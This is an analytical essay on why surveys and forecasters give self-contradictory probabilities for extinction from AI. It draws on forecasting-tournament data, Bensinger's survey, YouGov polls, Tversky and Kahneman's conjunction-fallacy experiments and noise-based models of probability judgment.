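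No individual said anything like this. The average is so high because of the superforecaster whose estimate went from 0.1% to 10%, and that person thought the event very unlikely. The other seven gave the event an 18% chance on average, but three of them said it wouldn't change their estimate of extinction, and one said it would lower theirs. The averages therefore combine a probability that came mostly from these seven with an increase that came mostly from one person.

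### Sixteen possible futures

In early 2024, seven of the eight superforecasters did a more demanding exercise that used the full law of total probability. It covered four warning events: the one about ordinary life, extinction-level pathogens becoming practical to make, AI unintentionally killing over a million people without an effective response, and developers shutting down an expensive AI system because it sought power.

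Each of the four events can happen or not, which gives 16 combinations. The superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction from AI if it occurred. The researchers made sure that the 16 probabilities added up to 100%, and showed the superforecasters the overall risk that their answers implied.

For the group as a whole, the implied risk was 0.94%, nearly four times the 0.25% from the main survey in July 2023. A simplified version with only two of the events, the pathogens and the mass deaths, shows how badly the older figure fits:

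| Future | Probability | Risk of extinction from AI | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events happen | 2.82% | 6.21% | 0.18 points |
| Any other combination | 97.18% | at least about 0.47% | at least about 0.46 points |
| All futures | 100% | | at least about 0.63 points |

Of the four combinations, the estimated risk is lowest, at 0.47%, when neither event happens. That is still nearly twice the 0.25% the group had given for the overall risk, so no change to the probabilities in the second column could bring the total down to 0.25%.

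The two sets of answers would be plainly incoherent if one person had given both on the same day, but they were given more than six months apart. According to McCaslin and colleagues, five of the seven people kept their old estimate of the overall risk. Of the other two, one went from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers suggest that recent events or the exercise itself may have changed these two people's minds.

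The two increases would raise the group's average to about 0.8% at most. The rest of the gap is probably another effect of averaging, since the team averaged the probabilities of the futures and the risks in them separately, then multiplied the averages.

Both people's estimates rose about fourfold. If the exercise was the cause, going through many possible futures raised their estimates, whereas critics of Carlsmith's method expect a long chain of steps to lower them. The five who didn't change their estimates are weaker evidence of coherent beliefs than they may seem, because everyone could see their earlier answers and the total they were supposed to match.

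### The adversarial collaboration

The eight superforecasters had already spent weeks on similar questions in the institute's 2023 follow-up to its tournament. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe that project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks, 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI worked together to find questions whose answers would change their views about existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of the questions would be settled by 2030. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

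Every two weeks, the researchers picked about 11 promising questions and asked for quick forecasts, suggesting ten minutes for each. For the conditional forecast, participants gave their probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event in the question happened.

Two of the worried participants, under the pseudonyms Vincent and Stella, gave very different answers about an economic boom, with the world economy growing by at least 15% a year:

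| | Vincent | Stella |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the boom | 35% | 52% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it happens | 60% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it doesn't | 13.9% | 19.8% |
| Implied overall risk | 30% | 10% |

Vincent thought that AI able to transform the economy could probably destroy the world too. Stella noticed that the question counted only production by AI under human control, so a boom would show that people had learned to control powerful systems. Both views make sense, and both sets of numbers satisfy the law of total probability.

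But they were bound to satisfy it. The data description in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* lists only the same three numbers as the later study, without the risk if the event doesn't happen. The oddly precise figures for that risk, 13.9% and 19.8%, must therefore have been calculated from the other three. Vincent's first two answers would have been compatible with any overall risk from 21% to 86%, and Stella's with anything from about 0.5% to 48.5%. Someone with quite confused beliefs about catastrophe could still give an overall risk within ranges that wide.

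Six of the worried participants also lowered their overall estimates during the project, one of them from 60% to 30%, partly because the public and governments had started to take AI risk more seriously. Suppose this person had earlier given some event a 50% chance, and catastrophe a 70% chance if that event happened. Those answers imply at least a 35% chance of catastrophe, which is consistent with the old estimate of 60% but not with the new one of 30%. Comparing the old conditional answers with the new overall estimate would therefore show a contradiction, even though the person had only changed their mind.

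The published data avoid this problem by recording a separate overall estimate for each question, so one person can have several. Typing errors are harder to deal with. Rosenberg and colleagues mention that one sceptic's estimate rose only because the first version contained a typo. Their report also has an appendix on coherence checking, so the public answers were probably partly corrected, as they were in the later study.

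The Forecasting Research Institute found that the sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the worried group gave them more weight. That difference could affect how people resolve contradictions in their own estimates. Someone who distrusts long arguments may keep the overall estimate and change the conditional ones, while someone who trusts them may do the reverse. Both would end up with coherent estimates, possibly at very different levels of risk, and researchers would need their original answers to tell which numbers they had changed.

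## Which contradictions come from how the question was read?

Some apparent contradictions disappear once people explain what they took the questions to mean. The best examples come from a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, whose organiser published comments from 19 respondents. Five of the 19 gave a pair of numbers that seems to break the subset rule, but at least three of them had read the questions in a way that makes their numbers coherent. Most surveys are published without such comments, so it is hard to tell how many of their contradictions have the same cause.

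### Bensinger's two questions

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, sent the survey to about 117 people at six organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind. 44 replied. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons:

| Reason | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
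| Humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | about 40% |

Technical safety research mainly aims to make AI systems do what people intend. If too little of this research ruined the future, it would therefore seem to do so through AI systems that don't do what people intend. The probability given for ruin from too little research should then be no higher than the probability given for ruin from such systems, and the medians are consistent with this.

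One respondent gave 10% for research and 5% for intentions. Bensinger had asked people to compare the real future with one in which humanity makes an enormous research effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years. The respondent thought that an effort on that scale might also fix failures of coordination, such as nuclear war or a lasting authoritarian regime. Too little research could then ruin a future in which every AI system does exactly what it is told. This is one way to fill in the details:

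| | Enough research would have prevented it | Research would not have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems don't do what people intended | 4% | 1% |
| AI systems do what people intended | 6% | not asked |

The left column adds up to the respondent's 10% and the top row to their 5%. The three numbers are invented to fit those totals, but any split works if at least five percentage points fall in the bottom left cell. Catastrophes outside Carlsmith's six premises leave a similar loophole.

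Here are all five people who gave the higher number for research:

| Too little research | AI not doing as intended | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Enough research could also fix failures of coordination |
| 73% | 70% | Some AI dangers other than misalignment have technical solutions too |
| 98% | 96% | People might deliberately use AI to save a small part of the future's value and lose the rest |
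| 68% | 63% | "Not enough research" includes cases where some people do the research and others don't apply it |
| 80% | 70% | A lot depends on whether "wanted" means what people want now or what they would want after reflection |

The comment beside 68% and 63% doesn't resolve the contradiction. If a company ignores the research and loses control of its AI, the AI isn't doing what the company intended, and the disaster counts towards both numbers. The comment beside 80% and 70% could resolve that contradiction, because an AI might give people what they want now and ruin the future in a way they would regret on reflection. But the respondent didn't say which meaning they used.

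Some people's estimates depended largely on how they read the question. One respondent gave 48% for research and 56% for intentions, but said the 56% would drop to about 38% if they took the wording literally, since the people deploying AI might themselves want something bad. The same beliefs could therefore put their estimate for intentions above or below their estimate for research. Another respondent gave 50% for intentions when including futures where nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, and perhaps 15% on a narrower reading.

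In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith points out that vague wording is less of a problem for one person than for a group, because one person can keep a single interpretation in mind. But they have to use the same interpretation for every question, and a survey with no room for comments can't show whether they did.

### How much worse is "drastically less"?

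A respondent who answered 20% to both of Bensinger's questions complained that "drastically less than it could have been" might describe a ruined world or a wonderful one that could have been far better. They tried to choose a number between the probabilities for these two readings. Suppose they gave a ruined world a 10% chance and any future that falls far short of its potential a 30% chance. Their 20% would then not be the probability of either, so no rule could determine how it should relate to their other answers.

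In the online discussion, Bensinger said that losing one of the galaxies humanity could reach would be too small a loss to count as an existential catastrophe, but losing a tenth of them would count. A commenter replied that some people would consider nine-tenths of the possible value a success, and suggested stating a percentage in the question. Bensinger agreed that this would have been better.

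Confusing extinction with other catastrophes can also hide a contradiction. Suppose a person incoherently believes that extinction has a 6% chance from AI but a 4% chance from all causes. A survey asks them for the chance of extinction from all causes and the chance of existential catastrophe from AI. If they take "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, they will answer 4% and 6%. Those answers look consistent, because existential catastrophe includes other outcomes besides extinction. A researcher who helped run another survey of AI risk specialists that year thought some people might have misread the term this way despite a written definition, since respondents often don't read clarifications.

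### Wars that AI makes worse

People can also disagree about what counts as "caused by AI". In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the general catastrophe question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kauk also asked them to choose the most likely cause from a list that included terrorists using AI to make pathogens and automated warfare getting out of control. The list makes clear that a war can count, but someone who answers the question without seeing it has to decide that for themselves.

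How a person reads "caused by AI" matters most when they estimate several causes separately. Suppose they give extinction a 5% chance from AI, 3% from nuclear war and 7% from any cause. The first two figures add up to 8%, which seems to contradict the 7% total. But if the person counted a 2% chance of extinction from an AI-started nuclear war under both causes, the chance of extinction from either is 5 + 3 − 2 = 6%, which is consistent with the total. An AI estimate higher than the total would be a contradiction under any reading of "caused by AI".

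### Conditions nobody mentioned

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that telling their Harvard audience to assume unimpeded AI development may have raised the answers. Other people may make a similar assumption without being told to, and may make it for one question but not the next.

Suppose a person thinks AI has a 30% chance of causing extinction if governments leave it alone and a 4% chance if they step in, and considers both equally likely. Their overall figure for AI should be 17%, and if they add two points for other causes, their total for extinction should be 19%. If they imagine unrestrained AI companies when they read the AI question, but think about the whole future when they read the question about all causes, they will answer 30% and 19%. These answers appear to violate the subset rule because the 30% is conditional on governments leaving AI alone, while the 19% covers both cases.

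One of Bensinger's respondents realized that readers might guess at what the estimates were conditional on. This person answered 1.9% and 2%, and added that they gave humanity about a 94% chance of achieving artificial general intelligence, so that nobody would attribute the low numbers to doubts about the technology.

### Concern is not a probability

Polls of the public often ask how *concerned* people are. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 American adults polled by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A few days later, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens about nine possible causes of extinction, including AI, and about extinction in general. These are some of the shares who were at least somewhat concerned, or thought the event at least somewhat likely:

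| End of the human race | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| From nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| From world war | 66% | 67% |
| From AI | 46% | 44% |
| From any cause | 43% | 18% within 10 years, 34% within 100, 51% within 1,000 |

A person who gives nuclear weapons a 1% chance of ending humanity can be very concerned about that chance and still think extinction unlikely. So the gap between the 66% who are concerned about nuclear weapons and the 34% who think extinction likely within 100 years doesn't have to be a contradiction. Rethink Priorities noted that people might read YouGov's question as asking how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel.

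People can also think AI is likely to cause extinction without treating it as a top issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Someone who gave the first answer but not the second may expect extinction to be centuries away, or think that politicians can't prevent it.

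Comparing concern with concern seems fairer. At least 23% of YouGov's respondents must have been concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity but not about humanity ending in general. YouGov calls this pattern an example of the conjunction fallacy. It is odd, but concern doesn't have to obey the rules of probability. YouGov also asked about extinction in general before mentioning any causes, so some people may not have thought of nuclear war until asked about it. The equivalent gap for AI was only three points, about the same as the poll's margin of error.

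The share of people who thought nuclear weapons likely to end humanity was 19 points higher than the share who thought extinction likely within 1,000 years. But the question about nuclear weapons presumably had no time limit, since the question about AI from the same list had none. Another 19% were unsure about the next 1,000 years, which could account for the whole gap. The poll's question about the next million years would make a better comparison.

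Even a question about timing can mislead. When YouGov (2022) asked people how many years it would take for humans to die out, only 3% said less than 100. In the same poll, 9% thought a "human extinction event" was likely in their lifetime. Some of the other 6% may have pictured an asteroid impact that leaves survivors. Others may have answered "don't know" to the question about years, as 27% did.

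### Typing errors and inattention

Before analysing their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues had to correct answers such as "2033" from people who meant ten years from then and should have typed "10". Misplaced decimal points are harder to spot than calendar years. In Bensinger's survey, one person typed 80 and 70 where others had typed numbers such as 0.8 and 0.7. The opposite mistake is more likely to mislead. Someone asked for percentages may type 0.1 for the risk from all causes when they mean 10%. If they then correctly type 5 for the risk from AI, they will seem to put it at 50 times the risk from all causes.

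Errors like this should appear in the data as isolated contradictions in which one answer is wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. A form can catch many of them by repeating the answer another way, such as "You typed 0.1%, which is 1 in 1,000. Is that right?"

Cleaning the data can create new errors. Grace and colleagues changed "<20" to 20, which is reasonable for most purposes. But if a person typed "<20" as the percentage chance by one date and 15 for a later date, the cleaned answers would break the horizon rule, even though the original answers didn't.

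Inattentive people will probably contradict themselves on questions unrelated to AI as well. They may also finish very quickly or enter the same number repeatedly. A survey can include an attention check, such as an instruction to choose a particular option, but passing it shows only that the person read that instruction.

People can misunderstand a question even after reading every word of it. In YouGov's *Study of War* (2022), 61% of 2,219 people thought a major world conflict was likely in the next five years, but only 55% thought so for the next ten. Some may have taken "ten years" to mean only years six to ten. Others may have been less sure about the longer period, as the share answering "don't know" rose from 15% to 19%. The totals don't prove that anyone switched directly from "likely" to "unlikely".

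A comprehension check can detect a misreading before it affects the numbers. Researchers might ask respondents whether a war in 2028 would count as a war within ten years, or whether extinction by a virus that terrorists designed with AI would count as extinction from AI. Grace and colleagues similarly tested their new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students before the survey began. Some misunderstandings probably got through anyway. When they asked how much less progress AI would have made with half the funding or half the researcher effort, so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that they suspected confusion.

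### Rounding and zeros

Rounding can put two coherent estimates in the wrong order if a person rounds them differently. Someone who believes 0.6% for AI and 0.8% for all causes might type 1% for AI and then, after noticing that the form accepts decimals, 0.8% for the total. Converting ranges to single numbers can cause the same error. Kestin and Soares offered ranges instead of a blank box, and coded "under 5%" as 2.5%. If they had also asked the same people to type a total, someone who believed 1% for AI and 2% for all causes would have been recorded as answering 2.5% and 2%.

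To test for rounding, an analyst can replace each answer with the range it might have come from. An answer of 1% could stand for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so 1% for AI and 0.8% for all causes might be consistent. Rounding to whole percentages can't explain 6% for AI and 4% for all causes. Better still, researchers can tell respondents to use as many decimal places as they need, as Kauk did with the language models.

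Zeros are harder to interpret, because a person may type 0 to mean "impossible" or "too small to bother with". Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans in June 2023 for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and estimated that 13% of the population would answer exactly 0. Two months earlier, YouGov had offered "impossible" as an option, and 10% chose it for AI. The similar numbers suggest that many people who type 0 mean it literally. The comparison is rough, though, since some people may think AI could cause extinction only after 2100.

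If people often enter 0 to mean "very small", the data should show many answers at 0 and very few just above it. Someone who gives 0% for all causes and 0.1% for AI may only have been careless about the total. Researchers can check what people meant by asking anyone who enters 0 to choose between "impossible" and "less than 1 in a million".

### Asking people about the clash

The most direct way to check whether a contradiction is real is to show the person both answers and ask about them. They may have read the question differently if they say, "I was only thinking about the next few years." Someone who says "that can't be right" and changes a number has probably found a real contradiction, or at least a slip.

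But people who have just learned that they seem to have made a mistake may invent an interpretation that excuses it. Reasons they wrote down before then are better evidence of how they read the question. Bensinger's respondents could comment as they answered, and nobody had told them that their numbers clashed. However, the comments were optional, and people with high estimates were more likely to leave a substantial one, so there is less evidence about how people with low estimates read the questions.

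Even a multiple-choice question about reasons can help show whether a contradiction comes from how the question was read. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (AI Impacts, 2022, since updated) describes a March 2023 poll in which the pollster Public First asked people why they put the chance of extinction from AI within 100 years below 1%. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that something else, such as climate change or nuclear war, was more likely to destroy civilisation. If someone who gave that reason had also put the chance of extinction from all causes below the chance of extinction from AI, the contradiction would be hard to blame on the wording, because their reason implies that other causes are the greater danger.

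Researchers who ask people to fix conflicting answers, as McCaslin and colleagues did in their study of warning events, should publish each person's first answer and the reason for changing it. Readers could then count how many people had misread a question and how many had contradicted themselves.

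## What kind of thinking produces the contradictions that remain?

Misreadings, slips and rounding explain some of the contradictions in people's estimates of AI risk, and psychologists have several explanations for the rest. People may judge an event by how good a story it makes. They may have a consistent view but report it with random error, or have no settled view and make up an answer to each question. They may also use their estimates to show how worried they are. Surveys of AI researchers are fairly good evidence that random error isn't the whole explanation, but nobody seems to have collected the data needed to tell the other three apart.

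### Judging by the story

In the best-known experiment on this kind of mistake, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about a woman called Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which breaks the subset rule because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

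Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy and blamed the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a description. Linda doesn't sound like a bank teller, but she sounds a little more like a feminist one. When the researchers said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, nearly everyone got the order right.

They also tried several ways of making the mistake easier to notice:

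| Version of the Linda problem | People | Share who put the feminist bank teller higher |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 students | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 students | 82% |
| Rate each, with the wider one reading "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 students | 56% |
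| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students trained in statistics | 36% |

A plausible cause can make a more detailed story seem more probable, just as a personality description can. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack *and* was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the question paired one man's heart attack with another man's age, which removed the link between the two.

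The same thing seems to happen in forecasting. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people, mostly professional analysts, about the year ahead. Each forecaster saw only one of two scenarios. The geometric mean estimate was 0.14% for a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and 0.47% for a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. Adding the invasion as a cause more than tripled the average estimate.

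Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when a scenario includes a cause, people are drawn towards the easier question of how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred. An invasion would probably have wrecked relations, and that high conditional probability may have raised people's estimates that both events would happen. However, people don't simply answer the easier question. In a version of the heart-attack problem that asked for percentages, the students who broke the rule said on average that 45% of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Other students, asked what percentage of men over 55 had had one, said 59%.

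Mentioning "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" may raise estimates in the same way as mentioning the invasion of Poland. People who think a loss of control would probably end in catastrophe may let that belief raise their estimate that both will happen. This would explain why the median answer in AI Impacts' surveys was 10% when the question included this cause and 5% when it asked about AI in general. Extinction from AI may likewise be easier to picture than extinction from "any cause", which describes no particular sequence of events.

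If people judge by the story, most of their contradictions should favour the event that is easier to picture, and more than half of a group may make them. But they should make few contradictions between dates, because an earlier date rarely makes a better story. In another experiment, 96 students ranked possible results for a runner whose best mile time was 4:06. About three-quarters thought that a fast second half and a mile under four minutes were more likely together than one of them alone. Nobody thought a mile under 4:00 was more likely than a mile under 4:06, and dates fit inside one another just as obviously as those times do.

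The high percentages say little about how common such mistakes are in general, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke them.

### Were people really mistaken?

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argue that people in these experiments were making sensible guesses about what the questions meant. People may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean "Linda is a bank teller and *not* a feminist" when the other option mentions feminism. In everyday speech, "probable" can also mean something closer to "plausible".

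Several of Tversky and Kahneman's results are hard to explain this way. More than half of the students still preferred the feminist bank teller, even though the words "whether or not" rule out the non-feminist reading and the bet doesn't mention probability. Doctors made the same mistake about patients' symptoms 91% of the time, and 60 of the 62 who were asked said they had not assumed the symptom was the patient's only one. The Istanbul forecasts avoid the problem because, as the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, people who saw only the statement about diplomatic relations had no reason to read it as "suspension but no invasion".

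Misreading probably still explains part of the 85%, since clearer wording brought the figure down to 57%.

Gigerenzer also argues that many such biases disappear when a problem uses frequencies instead of probabilities. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins finds this argument more convincing as a research programme than as an attack on the original findings. Tversky and Kahneman had already noticed the effect. When they asked what *percentage* of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher number. When they asked *how many of 100 men* belonged to each group, only 25% did. The figure fell to 11% when students also had to say how many of the men were over 55. Frequencies therefore help a great deal, but some people still make the mistake.

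Gigerenzer also objected that the rules of probability apply only to events that can happen repeatedly. Humanity can go extinct only once, so by his argument no one's estimates of extinction could break the rules. But the betting argument for coherence doesn't depend on repetition, since a person can lose money on a single event. People also break the rules when they estimate repeated events such as the weather.

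### Random error around a steady view

*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) describes an experiment in which 83 people estimated how often the weather in Ireland was, for example, cloudy, cold, "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". People gave an "and" a higher estimate than one of its parts in 49% of cases, and an "or" a lower estimate than one of its parts in 51%. Someone who gives extinction from AI a higher probability than extinction from any cause makes the second mistake, because "any cause" means AI or something else. Half of the participants gave their answers as frequencies, which made little difference.

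Costello and Watts think that people basically follow the rules of probability but that judgment noise disturbs their answers. In their model, a person recalls a number of days and counts the cloudy ones, but misremembers each day with probability d. Let p be the true share of cloudy days in the person's memory. Cloudy days that the person remembers correctly contribute p(1 − d) to the estimate, and clear days misremembered as cloudy contribute (1 − p)d. The average estimate is therefore

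p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

This pulls every estimate towards 50%. If d is 5%, an event that really makes up 3% of the person's memories gets an average estimate of 7.7%, and one that makes up 4% gets 8.6%. The gap shrinks, but the more common event still has the higher average.

Individual answers can end up in the wrong order because they scatter around these averages. Applied to extinction, the model makes a person's answer for AI higher than their answer for all causes when

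error in the AI answer − error in the all-causes answer > (1 − 2d) × [P(any cause) − P(AI)]

If the person thinks AI is almost the only danger, the right-hand side is close to zero. The order of the two answers then depends on which has the larger error, and each is equally likely to have it. Noise that affects both answers equally can therefore reverse at most half of the pairs.

The earlier noise model, which treats the error as a multiple, suits small probabilities better. Suppose a person's underlying estimate of the risk is 3% for AI and 4% in total, and each answer is independently off by a typical factor of 2 instead of 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, each answer has a standard deviation of ln 2, or 0.69, and their difference has one of 0.69 × √2, or 0.98. The true gap is ln(4/3), or 0.29, which is also about 0.29 standard deviations because the standard deviation is close to 1. If the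 errors follow a bell curve on this scale, the AI answer exceeds the total 38% of the time. If the underlying total is 10%, the gap is 1.23 standard deviations, and the AI answer exceeds the total only about 11% of the time.

If this is what happens, averaging several independent answers from the same person should remove most of the contradictions:

| Answers averaged for each question | Chance of a reversal if the risks are 3% and 4% | Chance of a reversal if they are 3% and 10% |
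|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 11% |
| 4 | 28% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 12% | less than 1 in a million |

Rounding can hide this effect at first. The psychologist Nilsson and colleagues asked people the same questions twice and found more contradictions in the averages than in the separate answers. Costello and Watts found the same pattern in a simulation with noise alone, with contradictions rising from 16% to 19%. Their explanation is that rounded answers often tie, and averaging breaks some of the ties in the wrong direction.

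Costello and Watts's best evidence comes from sums in which the noise should cancel out. One of them is

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

The rules of probability make this sum zero. In the model, each of the four answers is shifted up by the same amount, d, and two of them are subtracted, so the sum should average zero despite the noise. In the experiment it averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale. A second experiment, with 66 people, used two such sums. They averaged −3.9 and +3.8, which is weaker support for the model, even though together they average almost exactly zero. Sums that should have one d left over averaged about 25 points, and sums that should have two left over averaged about 51. People with noisier answers also broke the rules more often. The correlation was 0.57, but it is partly built in, because Costello and Watts estimated each person's noise from some of the same answers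 that contained the mistakes.

To fit estimates of extinction, the model needs much less noise than the weather experiment's d of about 25%. With that d, even an event people considered impossible would get an average estimate of about 25%. In the 2018 survey of Americans on Mechanical Turk, the average estimate for extinction within 50 years was 8%, so d could not have averaged more than 8%. *Variance and accuracy in probability estimation from samples* (2020) raises the more general problem that theories of this kind tend to assume there is enough random variation to produce the mistakes. The factor of 2 in the example is also an assumption.

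Equal noise also can't explain all of the results for Linda. With the "whether or not" wording, 57% of students rated the feminist bank teller higher than the bank teller, and 16% rated her lower. Equal noise should have produced at least as many answers in the right order as in the wrong one. Costello and Watts later allowed for extra noise in judgments about combined events. The extra noise pulls the average estimate for an unlikely combination further towards 50%, so it can exceed the average estimate for one of its parts.

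### A new answer every time

Nobody has memories of human extinction to count. People can imagine futures, though, and Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that they estimate probabilities from a small sample of remembered or imagined cases. If a person imagines N futures and S of them end in extinction, the estimate is

(S + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

The β keeps a small sample from producing an extreme answer. Someone who imagines ten futures and sees no extinction in any of them shouldn't conclude that extinction is impossible. Zhu and colleagues estimated β at 0.27 from how often English speakers use phrases for different probabilities. With that β, a person who imagined ten futures would answer 2.6% if none ended in extinction, 12% if one did, and 22% if two did.

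The average estimate matches the one in Costello and Watts's model when d equals β ÷ (N + 2β). Apparent memory errors could therefore be a sensible correction for having imagined so few cases.

Zhu and colleagues assume that people imagine a new set of cases for each question, so they expect some incoherence. Suppose the person whose underlying risks are 3% for AI and 4% in total imagines ten futures for each question. They would give AI the higher number about 18% of the time, give the total the higher number about 26% of the time, and give equal answers the remaining 56% or so. So if people think this way, a survey should find many ties as well as reversals.

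In this model, people have no stored number to report, but they draw their examples from a steady picture of the world. The examples may also depend on the question. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "-ing", and the median answer was about 13. Other students, asked about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, gave a median of about 5. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but words ending in "-ing" come to mind more easily.

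If the examples vary in this way, a person may have no single underlying estimate. Tversky and Kahneman quote the statistician Dennis Lindley's view that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out", but disagree, suspecting that incoherence goes deeper than random error. If they are right, asking a person the same question many times would give a steady average for that wording, but the averages for two wordings could still contradict each other.

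People's estimates of the chance of extinction seem to depend heavily on how they arrive at them. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 568 American participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying an event's likelihood by the size of its consequences, with examples that included a volcanic eruption. The trained participants then put the chance of human extinction this century at a median of 5%, compared with 12% for the others. The training seems unlikely to have taught them anything about extinction itself. The "1 in X" format in the tournament's public surveys changed people's answers even more.

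But the training's effect doesn't show that people had no underlying view. Practice with probabilities may have made their answers less noisy, and in Costello and Watts's model, less noise lowers estimates for unlikely events.

Making up a new answer each time could also explain why lists of dangers raise people's estimates. Zhu and colleagues report that people may judge someone more likely to be "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer" than to be "a lawyer". Naming common types helps people think of examples, though naming rare types can have the opposite effect. A survey that asks about extinction "from AI, nuclear war, a pandemic or any other cause" may therefore get a higher total, and fewer contradictions, than one that asks about extinction without naming causes.

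### Numbers that show concern

One of Tversky and Kahneman's students accepted that the answer about Linda broke the rule, but said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." People may treat questions about AI risk the same way. Someone might give a 50% chance of extinction from AI to express that AI is an emergency, and then give 30% for extinction from all causes because that question doesn't seem to be about AI.

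In the 2022 persuasion tournament, Karger and colleagues found that people strongly convinced of the danger from AI made particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. If they are right, the forecasters believed their numbers, but their allegiance influenced what they believed.

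A sincere forecaster with no allegiance could produce the same pattern. If someone thinks current AI is fairly safe but expects very dangerous superhuman AI by 2060, they should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for the end of the century.

The strong proponents also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. The tournament rewarded accurate predictions of what others would say, so they must have lost points for this. Someone who gave a high number only to make a statement could still have predicted everyone else's answers accurately. The overestimates suggest that the proponents really found the case for AI risk convincing and expected others to agree.

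Coleman and colleagues, who studied extinction in general rather than just from AI, also found evidence that people's numbers have little to do with their attitudes. In one experiment, they asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to be society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a threat to a city of one million people. This lowered the median for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, presumably because the city question reminded people how much worse extinction would be.

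The lower requirement had no detectable effect on the priority people gave to preventing extinction. It should have raised that priority if people set their priorities by comparing the likelihood of extinction with the likelihood they require. Participants compared preventing extinction with issues such as healthcare and education on a scale from −3 to +3, with higher numbers giving more priority to preventing extinction. The average was 0.64 for people who had first thought about the city and 0.54 for the others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

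Some people's estimates contradicted their stated priorities. In a smaller survey of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But 71% said extinction would have to be more likely than they had estimated for this to be the top priority. So at least 34% called it the top priority while implying that extinction was too unlikely to justify that. This doesn't break any rule of probability, but these people can't have based their priorities on their estimates.

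The same research counts against the idea that estimates of extinction simply express concern. The median estimate dropped from 12% to 5% with training, but priorities were almost the same, at −0.69 with training and −0.68 without. If the estimates measured concern, the priorities should have fallen too. Coleman and colleagues caution that people may still base their priorities partly on their beliefs about likelihood.

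Concern or allegiance could therefore influence an estimate without fully determining it. The influence should be strongest among people who are very worried about AI, and on questions about distant dates. People who want to dismiss the danger may bias their estimates too, but lowering an estimate for AI can't push it above the total.

### Which explanations fit the evidence on AI risk?

The explanations make different predictions, although most of them allow for fewer contradictions when people see both questions together:

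| Explanation | Direction of the contradictions | Averaging many answers from one person | Seeing both questions together | Who should do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by the story | Towards the event that is easier to picture, possibly in most people | Little change | Fewer, if the overlap is obvious | People trained in statistics, if the overlap is obvious |
| Equal noise in both answers | Random, in at most half of people | Fewer, unless the two risks are almost equal | Fewer, if people use one answer to work out the other | People with steadier answers |
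| A new answer every time | Towards whatever each question brings to mind | Fewer, but only those due to chance | Fewer, because the first answer is still in mind | People who have already worked out a number |
| Concern or allegiance | AI too high among worried people | Little change | Fewer, but people may adjust only the total | People with less at stake in the debate |

The direction of the contradictions is the most useful evidence so far. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average estimate was higher for catastrophe from loss of control than for catastrophe from AI in general, and higher for catastrophe than for "extremely bad" outcomes. Noise that affects both answers equally can't explain either gap.

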